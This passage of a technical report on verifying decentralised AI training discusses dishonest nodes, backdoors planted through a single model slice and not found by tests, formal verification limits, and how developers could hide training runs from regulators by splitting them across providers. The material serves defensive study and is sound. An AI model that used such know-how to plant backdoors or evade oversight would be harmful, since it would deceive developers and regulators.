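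The tests placed a fixed share of dishonest nodes on each slice, but a network that assigns nodes at random can put more of them on some slices than on others. Suppose a tenth of a large pool is dishonest and each of 13 slices gets eight nodes. The chance that at least one slice has four or more dishonest nodes is about 6%, rising to about 79% if a quarter of the pool is dishonest. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many dishonest nodes a network can tolerate, but for 16 slices with eight copies each and a 5% risk of failure, the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 copies of each slice, the formula allows about 528 dishonest nodes out of 1,600.

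Coordination also makes detection harder. In most tests, only 15–33% of the dishonest nodes attacked at the same time. Detection worked until about 60% attacked at once, after which false accusations rose sharply. Random routing adds to the risk because an undetected dishonest node sends its output to many nodes and gradually distorts every verifier's running average. The verifiers might then accuse all the honest nodes that hold the same slice.

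SENTINEL's analysis also assumes that all copies of a slice have the same weights. In Pluralis-8B, the copies drift apart between averaging steps, and according to Avraham and colleagues, each step averages only a small fraction of the weights, so the verifiers might need wider limits.

### Changes that leave performance intact

Someone who wants to stop a training run has to make the model worse, which raises the loss and usually pushes activations or error signals out of their normal range. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so someone planting one has reason to keep these measurements normal. Even if a few examples with the trigger pass through the slices, they make up a tiny part of each average. Widening the accepted range to avoid false accusations lets the attacker make larger changes without being detected.

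*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who controlled only a middle slice during fine-tuning could plant a backdoor that still worked in 60% of cases after safety training. Trusting only the first and last slices is therefore not enough. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL is meant to prevent disruption and that backdoors remain a separate threat.

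Repeating the work has an advantage here because it tests whether a result is correct rather than whether it looks unusual. To catch a hidden change, though, the checker must know which weights the slice should have. If it copies the node's current weights, an altered slice will pass. Besides records at the slice boundaries like VeriLLM's, the network would need a commitment to each slice's weights and a way to replay the weight updates. Checking every step this way means repeating all the computation, while checking a random sample would probably miss a change made in only a few steps, which tests of the finished model would then have to catch.

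## From checked parts to a checked whole

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that each node ran the agreed program on the agreed data, each slice passed on the correct activations, and the final weights match the published fingerprint. This establishes execution integrity for the entire run, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves acceptably.

### A bad plan carried out perfectly

A training plan covers the data, the program, the settings and whatever the program rewards. Poisoned documents in the data can cause harm, but so can the rest of the plan. A company might fine-tune a customer service model and reward every conversation after which the customer doesn't write again. The model may then learn to discourage people from complaining. Or a programmer might reverse a sign, so that training favours the answers reviewers liked least. In both cases, every node computes exactly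 what the plan requires, and reruns produce the same harmful model bit for bit.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) argue that methods for verifying computation seem ill-suited to judging a model's accuracy, even if the verifier can read the model's code. They add that related work on verifying learning mostly checks whether someone carried out a particular procedure, rather than how good the resulting model is.

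Execution integrity makes bad behaviour easier to investigate. If tests expose a fault, the verifier can rule out tampering during the run and look for the cause in the plan or the data.

### How small errors combine

A second gap between checking the parts and checking the whole arises when each slice has its own tolerance for rounding differences. Later slices can amplify the errors that reach them, so the total error can exceed the sum of the tolerances.

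Suppose a model has ten slices, each may add an error of 0.001, and each can double an error in its input. The error is 0.001 after the first slice, 2 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003 after the second and 0.007 after the third. After the tenth it can reach

0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 1.023

which is about a hundred times the 0.010 that simple addition would give. In general, if each of n slices adds an error of e and multiplies incoming errors by g, the largest final error is e × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1), or n × e if g is exactly 1. The result depends heavily on g:

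| Each slice multiplies incoming errors by | Largest error after ten slices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 29.5 |

If the final numbers are logits, an error of 0.010 in one of them changes that token's odds against another by 1%. An error of 1.023 multiplies the odds by 2.8, which is often large enough to change the answer.

This bound assumes that every slice's error takes exactly the form that later slices amplify most, but honest rounding errors rarely do. They have different signs and partly cancel, so if g is 1, ten random errors of 0.001 typically combine to about 0.003. Most language models also have layers that add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, which helps keep small errors small. *NanoZK*, which proves a model's layers one at a time, uses lookup tables for some functions, introducing errors of about 0.00001. These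 errors had no measurable effect on perplexity in three language models, but perplexity more than doubled when the researchers replaced the tables with a crude polynomial approximation.

The worst case matters again if one person controls several slices and can choose the errors. Developers could try to limit g during training, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such limits prevent a model from focusing its attention sharply on particular tokens, which it must do to carry out step-by-step procedures. A verifier can avoid the problem with exact checks. It can also run a few questions through all the slices itself and compare the final answers. This reveals the combined error but requires all the weights.

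### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. One standard problem concerns small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. One might try to prove that, for every input in which the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network does not recommend staying on course.

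The verification tool searches the set for an input that satisfies the network's equations and violates the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the property holds for every input in the set.

Most tools work with ranges. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x, another computes 1 − x, and the output is their sum, which is always 1. A tool that tracks each neuron's range separately has both between 0 and 1, so it calculates that the output lies between 0 and 2 and can't prove that it never exceeds 1.5. If the tool splits the input range at x = 0.5, the neurons' ranges in each half add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the proof succeeds.

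In a large network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the tool may need an enormous number of splits. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each neuron has two cases. The collision networks have 300 such neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but for every known method that always finds a counterexample or rules one out, the running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

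Tools nevertheless do well on many practical problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the field's annual contest. The winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as Covenant-72B.

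Language models are even harder to verify because they are transformers, whose attention operations are harder to analyse. A benchmark for transformers used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers, which its designers had simplified to make verification possible. Covenant-72B has nearly a million times as many parameters. The benchmark also tested only a modest property, that changing each colour value in a particular image by at most 1/255 of its range does not change the label.

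For a language model, a practical proof needs a different kind of input set, one with enough structure to analyse as a whole. With 128,000 possible tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, need about as many queries as there are inputs.

Stating the property is also a problem, since nobody has a formula for "contains no useful instructions for making a weapon". The competition's language benchmark avoids this by checking a two-layer classifier with about 4,000 parameters. One version detects when a person asks a chatbot whether it is human. A much larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the classifier's input. The tool must prove that the classifier gives the right result for every point in a box around several paraphrases of a question,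 but the proof doesn't cover the larger model.

Even a successful proof may not apply exactly to the machine that runs the model. Ladner and colleagues note that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real machines round, so results very close to the limit may differ. The tools can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such failure. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

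### Promises between the parts

If a network is too large to verify at once, the verifier can divide it and prove that each part's output satisfies one property whenever its input satisfies another. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose the first part feeds into the second. If the first part's output satisfies B whenever its input satisfies A, and the second part's output satisfies C whenever its input satisfies B, then every network input that satisfies A leads to an output that satisfies C.

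*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes CoVeNN, a system that finds such promises automatically. In its worked example, a small network has one input between −2 and 2 and another between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that its first output always exceeds its second. CoVeNN cuts the network into two halves, connected by two numbers:

1. It calculates safe but wide ranges for the two numbers, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. These are too wide to prove the property for the second half.
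2. It tries many inputs and sees values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. These ranges are too narrow to trust, because another input might fall outside them.
3. It guesses ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and tries to prove that the first half always stays within them.
4. If that fails, it uses what it has managed to prove to widen them to −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These hold for every allowed input and are narrow enough to prove the property for the second half.

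CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties tested, while the better of two leading tools proved 14 on its own. Much of the improvement came from needing less memory at a time. The deepest network had 110 convolutional layers but only 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by splitting the network into three parts.

The method looks well suited to a model already divided into slices across nodes. In principle, each node could prove a guarantee about its own slice, and the verifier would only have to check that the guarantees fit together. The difficulty is deciding what to guarantee, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls the main challenge of assume-guarantee reasoning.

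Combining checks of separate components is easier when the numbers passed between them have an agreed meaning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses autonomous systems that use a neural network to interpret images. It leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates the weakest condition on the network's outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe. A monitor can then check that condition while the system runs. This is feasible because engineers know what the outputs represent, such as the position of a vehicle. Even so, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) cites only one earlier attempt to prove such a physical system safe by combining proofs about its neural and other parts.

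The activations passed between two slices of a language model have no such agreed meaning. A node could guarantee that activation 1,207 stays between −3 and 3, but this may hold both when the model explains a recipe and when it explains how to make a poison. A guarantee that the activations never represent a plan to deceive the user would be more useful, but nobody knows how to express it in terms of activation values.

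Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing meanings by training a second network to translate activations into features with readable labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable these translations are. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence changed its strongest features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In the least stable case, at one layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place. Part of the change may come from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next token after 21% of the synonym swaps. Either way, a promise based on the labels could fail when someone rephrases a question.

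Ladner and Althoff want to verify a whole language model block by block, by proving that each block's outputs fall within the range of inputs for which the next block's proof holds. They haven't yet done this even for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, because the ranges they can verify are too small, by a factor of about five at one layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves some properties of attention in GPT-2's first two layers.

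### Several learned controllers together

Verifying components that respond to one another is harder than verifying a chain. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) deals with moving agents, each with a neural network that steers it away from the others. The usual method works forwards, calculating a convex region that contains every position an agent could reach. An agent can pass an obstacle on either side, so the region has to include both routes. Because the region is convex, it also includes everything between those routes, including the obstacle. The method therefore couldn't prove that the agents were safe, although no simulated agent hit anything.

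The researchers' own method, ReBAR, works backwards from a collision to calculate a region containing every starting position that could lead to one. In their example, that region lay entirely inside the other agent. An agent could start there only if the two had already collided, so the system was safe. The outcome depended on how the method approximated the agents' joint behaviour, which checking each controller separately would not have revealed. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends joint verification to agents that remember earlier events.

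Agents can also make promises that depend on one another. One car might promise to keep left as long as the other keeps right, and the other might promise to keep right as long as the first keeps left. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts, in which each agent must meet its obligation provided that all the others meet theirs. Together, the obligations must imply that the whole system is safe. In a network of strangers, one dishonest node can break its promise, and the other nodes are then no longer bound by theirs.

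### Testing a model that nobody holds

No one can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave, so a verifier has to test it. Testing is harder when each node holds only a slice of the model and keeps its weights secret.

The verifier can still send test questions through the network, but each owner can change its slice after the test or use an altered slice only for questions that don't look like tests. The verifier should therefore mix test questions with ordinary traffic and keep testing after launch. Some tests are also impossible from outside, such as retraining the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

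The owners could instead send their slices to an evaluator they all trust, or encrypt them for a secure chip that runs only an agreed test program and releases only the scores. The chip would have to hold the whole model or process it in parts.

An evaluator without enough memory for the whole model can load one slice at a time. It runs all the test questions through the first slice, stores the activations, replaces the first slice with the second, and repeats this through the last slice. With 4,096 activations per token at two bytes each, 1,000 questions of 500 tokens need about 4 gigabytes of storage between slices. This method works well for multiple-choice tests, which need only one pass. For written answers, the evaluator must load every slice again for each new token, so a 500-token answer from a model with seven slices means loading slices 3,500 times. The method saves memory but doesn't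 keep the weights secret from the evaluator, which eventually sees all of them.

However the verifier gets answers, they show little about rare failures. If 10,000 random questions produce no bad answers, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. A service that answers a million similar questions a day could still get 300 of them wrong. A backdoor is much harder to find, and someone who controls a single middle slice can plant one. If its trigger is a sequence of five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, one random guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10²⁵ chance of finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can backdoor a classifier so that no efficient tester who can only query the model can find even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

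### Linking the tested model to the one in use

A good test result is useful to customers only if the network serves the model that was tested. The evaluator can commit to the tested weights by publishing their Merkle root, and later checks can test whether the nodes used those weights, for example through activation fingerprints. The commitment should also cover anything else that can change an answer, including the number format, hidden instructions, sampling settings and any adapter.

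If the model is split, the commitment has to fix which slices belong together as well as the contents of each slice. Suppose the network saves a new version of every slice each day. Monday's third slice and Tuesday's fourth may both have valid fingerprints, even though nobody has tested them together. Committing to one Merkle root over all the slices of a version, in order, prevents such mixtures.

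Copies of the same slice can also differ, as they did in Pluralis-8B between averaging steps. If seven slices had 20 slightly different copies each, there would be 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible combinations. The network should therefore give every copy of a slice the same weights before the evaluator begins. Any later update creates a new model, which needs a new commitment and new tests.

### Choosing between two models with competing experts

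After an update, the verifier may want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Finding out can be expensive even for someone who has both versions. Canetti and colleagues give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. To find out which prediction is right, a researcher may have to make and purify the proteins and examine them under an electron microscope.

Refereed learning gives a weak verifier access to two competing provers, which have much more computing power or better access to the correct answers. The verifier assumes that at least one prover is honest but doesn't know which. The method is similar to a dispute over a training run, except that the provers disagree about which model makes fewer mistakes.

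The practical version works like this:

1. The verifier picks random questions and sends them to both provers.
2. The provers report how each model answers, and the verifier keeps the questions on which the models disagree.
3. For a small sample of these, the provers also report the correct answers.
4. If the provers disagree about any fact, the verifier checks one such fact itself. This exposes the liar, and the verifier uses the other prover's reports from then on.
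5. The verifier chooses the model with fewer mistakes in the sample.

With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model, plus η. The verifier sets ε and η in advance. For example, if ε is 0.1, η is 0.001 and the better model is wrong 2% of the time, the chosen one is wrong at most 2.3% of the time. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 101,000 questions, but the provers need to find the correct answers to only about 101 of them, and the verifier needs to find at most one. An earlier protocol with a single prover needs roughly 1,000 correct answers that the prover hasn't seen to estimate a model's error rate to within 0.001.

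This version can miss differences smaller than η. If the new model gives dangerous answers to one question in 100,000, random questions will rarely reveal it. Canetti and colleagues therefore also describe a strict version without η, in which the chosen model's error rate is at most (1 + ε) times the better model's, however small both rates are. If some mistakes are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

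For the strict version, the verifier needs a random sample of the questions on which the models disagree, and these may be extremely rare. It can't find them alone or trust a prover to pick them fairly, so it first gets a reliable count. Suppose one prover claims 48 disagreements, with 30 in the first half of all possible questions and 18 in the second. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. The other prover names a half with a false count, the first prover divides it again, and so on until a single question remains, which the verifier checks itself. If each question is 40 bits long, this takes 40 rounds. To choose a random disagreement, the verifier draws a random number, say 17, asks for the seventeenth disagreement in an agreed order, and uses the same method to confirm that exactly 16 come before it.

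The verifier does little work, but in general the provers have to go through every possible question. For 40-bit questions, that is about a trillion. A prompt of 20 tokens takes about 340 bits, so the provers would face the same 10¹⁰² possibilities that rule out exhaustive verification. Canetti and colleagues prove that under any general method, provers who can only query the models must do exponential work. The same is true of provers who can read the models' code, assuming that certain well-known logic problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. The provers can work efficiently in special cases, such as models whose answers depend on only a few known bits of the input.

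For language models, that leaves the version with η. It also requires a correct answer for each question, or at least an agreed way to judge answers, which is difficult when judging whether an answer is harmful. Since the result is only a comparison, the verifier will still choose one of the two models if both have the same backdoor.

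## What a regulator can establish from outside

All the checks described so far begin with a run or a model that someone has shown to the verifier. A regulator may own none of the nodes and may not know that they exist. It has to rely on what the law requires developers to report and on evidence from hardware purchases, power use and network traffic.

### Rules that assume a large site

Laws on advanced AI usually determine which models they cover by how much computation went into training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model above it poses systemic risk, so the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to Secure Privacy's *California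 SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

Computation appeals to regulators because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. The first reason holds only if the computation is concentrated at a large site. California's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made that assumption explicit. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as published by ETO AGORA, defines a computing cluster as machines connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw about 130 megawatts according to *Mechanisms to Verify International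 Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The reported download limit for Covenant-72B's nodes was 200 times slower than the bill's minimum, so the definition would have counted each node separately, however many joined.

Current thresholds avoid this problem in principle, because they count a model's computation wherever it took place. But Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

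It's also unclear who would report for an open network. SB 53 applies to any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. It has a separate category for large developers, which Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes as companies with annual revenues over $500 million. A group of volunteers has no such revenue, and there may be no single entity that a court would recognise as the developer.

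### Declared and undeclared runs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the regulator's task into four parts:

1. Developers describe their declared runs accurately.
2. The declared runs follow the rules.
3. Known data centres do no large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

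A developer who wants to break the rules will choose the part where detection is least likely. If a regulator would catch 95% of violations in the first three parts but only 20% in the fourth, that developer has a 20% chance of being caught. Better inspections of declared sites wouldn't raise that chance.

The framework covers large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. A company that secretly spreads a run over fifty sites therefore qualifies, but fifty strangers who each contribute a machine may not, even if they train the same model.

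### Inspecting a declared run

Suppose a company declares a training run at three sites and lets an inspector in. The inspector can start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the company's purchase records. If the company bought more chips than the sites hold, the rest must be somewhere else.

The inspector can also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the area, but not to an address.

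Site records show how long the chips ran. Cloud providers already log chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and Ansari considers these records usable now. However, they cover only each provider's own customers, not privately owned machines.

Traffic between the sites should fit the declared training method. In Covenant-72B, a node uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round for about 6,190 rounds, so a node that took part throughout should have uploaded about 12 terabytes. If its internet provider recorded only 3 terabytes, the node can't have sent everything the declaration describes. Encryption hides the contents, so even a matching total doesn't show that the node sent the data it was supposed to.

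The most useful check compares the declared computation with the chip-hours. For a standard language model,

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the company declares 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The computation is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

which is below the EU threshold. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run needed

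6 × 10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours

The site records show 3,000 chips at one site, 2,000 at another and 1,000 at the third, all busy for 60 days. That makes 8.6 million chip-hours, twice as many as the run needed. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could have done 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put the company over the threshold.

A company may have used more chip-hours than its declared token count explains because its software was slow or because it abandoned some experiments. In an open run, part of the work also never reaches the model. The Covenant-72B run left out nearly a third of its nodes' contributions, so the nodes did about 44% more work than went into the model. If the declared token count covers only the contributions used, an honest open run will appear to have used too many chip-hours.

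The inspector also has to know which parameters to count. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters each token passes through belong in the formula. For Llama 4 Maverick, counting all the parameters would overstate the computation by a factor of about 24.

Even with the right figures, the check leaves a wide margin. If the inspector knows only that the chips ran at 35–45% of their top speed, 4.2 million chip-hours could amount to anywhere from 5.3 to 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That range spans about three times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of chips' expected speed and power use among the problems researchers still need to solve.

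A company could also overstate its token count to explain the extra chip-hours, so the inspector needs evidence that the declared training happened, such as proofs from committed training records.

Electricity meters can help detect training at a site that claims to do only inference. In synchronous training, the chips compute and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre and its meter, and concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this pattern and that hiding it is expensive. Earlier researchers took measurements much closer to the chips. A probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Readings from the chips' own sensors identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads when they were disguised.

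These figures are encouraging for inspections of known sites but less so for searches across many facilities. Suppose a regulator metered 10,000 facilities, ten of which were secretly training large models, and the test wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The test would produce about 300 false alarms and detect at most ten real cases.

### Searching for an undeclared run

A regulator looking for an undeclared run has to find the machines before it can inspect anything. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how the available signals weaken as sites get smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power:

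| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | 10 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 100 kilowatts |
| Data centres worldwide using at least that much | 335–1,325 | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Other users with similar demand | smelters, chip factories, large hospitals | hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | millions of US businesses |
| Cooling equipment visible from above | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | chillers like those on a hospital | ordinary air conditioning |

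Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so infrared images show much the same decline. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Four is too few to establish exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and that deliberate concealment could hide even sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

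The legal thresholds fall on both sides of this range. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run at California's threshold would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which satellites should be able to find if the chips are all at one site. A run at the EU threshold would need about 2,900, which may be too few for satellites to identify even at a single site. Splitting either run across sites leaves its total power use roughly the same or increases it, but each meter or satellite image shows only part of the total.

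Purchase records are a better way to find large collections of chips, because spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number someone has to buy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Ownership records don't show what the chips are doing, and they are less useful for finding a network whose members each own only a few.

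Network traffic is the only signal that can get stronger when a run is split up. Chips in a single data centre exchange their results over internal cables, so outsiders see little. In a decentralised run, the exchanges cross the internet, but they are encrypted, small and infrequent, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the pattern.

Informants don't depend on equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers human sources highly feasible within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fewer informants at small sites, which employ fewer people. But a run spread across many sites may need more people in total. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 people and 95% with 300. Loyalty, fear, and not knowing about the larger project would all lower these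 chances.

### Hidden runs and runs without an off-switch

Kryś and colleagues say these changes weaken regulation, partly because a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount of computation. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. Providers could detect it only if they shared and compared information about their customers and traffic. Kryś and colleagues say that customer identity checks and workload monitoring aren't developing fast enough to reduce the risk. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, extrapolates beyond the largest documented runs to estimate that developers could exceed the present thresholds using hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold.

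Another concern is whether a regulator could shut a model down. A model cannot be recalled once its weights are published, but running a large one for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres that a government can reach. If the authorities seized some of the nodes in a true peer-to-peer network, the rest could reorganise and keep running the model.

A run is unlikely to be both secret and spread among many owners. A secret run across many sites probably has one owner, whom the authorities can order to stop once they find it. The organizers of a network that anyone can join have to tell potential contributors how to join, so a regulator can join too. In a run like Covenant-72B, the regulator's node would receive the whole model and could test it at every stage. Such a network is easy to find, but it is hard to decide whom to hold responsible and how to stop it. A private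 group of trusted contributors would be a harder case, since it could have many owners without being open.

### What regulators could add

Ansari compares 20 ways of governing AI hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. The table is based mainly on those ratings, but the memory limit entry comes from Rahman and the whistleblower entry from Baker and colleagues.

| Measure | Readiness | Cost | Intrusion |
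|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | near-term | lower for new chips, since few factories make them | shows who owns which chips |
| Location checks | near-term, in software | under $1 million over several years | shows roughly where each chip is |
| Memory limit for registration | proposed; needs a registration system | paperwork for larger clusters | low |
| Site inspections | usable now | staff time for every visit | inspectors enter the premises |
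| Whistleblower protection | usable now | no new technology | low for people outside the project |
| Counting operations on the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more to spread | under 1% of chip area in one design | records how much work a chip does |

A registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments. The registry would be less complete for chips already sold, and it would probably leave out consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten exclude from their analysis and Baker and colleagues regard as intrusive to monitor.

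Registration rules also need a minimum cluster size. The strictest proposal would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman suggests also requiring it for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, because memory determines how large a model a node can hold. Ordinary research workstations would remain exempt, as would people who each contribute a single consumer card to a sliced model. A node with eight B200s, the minimum in Covenant-72B, would exceed both limits, so all of that run's contributors would have had to register.

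Inspectors can visit a data centre today, and Ansari sees no technical obstacle, but the number of sites makes inspection difficult. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. At that rate, visiting 1,000 sites once each would take more than 55 years. Inspectors would have to use purchase records and informants to choose where to go. Rahman suggests coordinating visits across a suspected network, because the network could keep training after losing a few nodes.

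Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Volunteers in an open network may not count as employees. Rahman expects reporting programmes to work well against private developers and poorly against governments, since a programme in one country can't easily protect people in another.

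Baker and colleagues propose combining such programmes with interviews, national intelligence, security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and power sensors. They want each method to work independently, so that a developer who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The technical methods need much more development before they could withstand a developer determined to cheat. Recording devices and sensors also have to go into every site, which makes them impractical for a network of hundreds of homes.

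### What monitoring could take away

Some people want decentralised training because it gives governments and large companies less control. Kryś and colleagues hope it could produce cheap models that their users own collectively. It could also let people train on private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without handing it to a central company. Countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their citizens' data within their borders.

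Monitoring can do harm. Ansari warns that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, or that rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors and academic researchers. Countries that import chips may also object to controls that let a foreign government switch the chips off.

Some of these measures threaten privacy more than others. Registering a hospital's chips reveals that it owns them but nothing about its patients, whereas recording the traffic between those chips could expose medical data. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing sensitive records on secure machines that release only a little information, such as whether the run complied. They would also limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

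Control can remain concentrated even when the hardware is spread out. Few people can afford a node with eight B200s, and in Covenant-72B a single validator's list determined whose contributions were used.

### Whether compute governance can survive

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thinks this approach is based on a misunderstanding of AI. His *It's Just Distributed Computing* argues that AI is a general function of distributed computing, which has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. According to the abstract of his *Rethinking AI Governance*, governing AI presumes control over data, chips, the internet, cloud services and software. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and reports that Mueller considers such total control unrealistic at best.

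Regulators can watch the largest training runs without controlling all computing, because these runs need thousands of specialised chips and the supply chain for those chips is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government can act at these points in the supply chain without knowing what happens on every home computer.

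Kryś and colleagues make a related case for export controls. New training methods change how developers can connect their chips but don't reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and will still have more chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could put more emphasis on memory speed and on the connections between chips within a node, which remain important when the links between nodes are slow.

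This answers Mueller for the largest models, but his objection is much stronger for smaller ones. Twenty Covenant-72B nodes with eight B200s each have about as much computing power as 360 H100s. Satellites would probably miss that many chips even if they were all in one building. Finding every run of this size would require the broad surveillance that Mueller describes. Regulators don't have to find such runs under current thresholds, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Regulators would have to lower their thresholds to keep covering the same abilities, which would bring many more machines under the rules.

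Baker and colleagues accept that regulators probably can't indefinitely prevent any particular ability from spreading. They see monitoring as a way to learn what the newest models can do while others prepare defences. Even this use of monitoring depends on timing. Ansari warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Chips that count their own operations would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, by the estimate in the table, even if development began immediately.

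## Working out the cost and choosing a method

Published overheads for these checks are hard to compare because they count different things. One paper includes the verifier's computing time but leaves out storage, while another reports only what the trainer pays. A full bill has five items:

1. extra work by the nodes, such as making results reproducible
2. recomputation by verifiers
3. storage and traffic for the evidence
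4. delay before anyone can rely on the result
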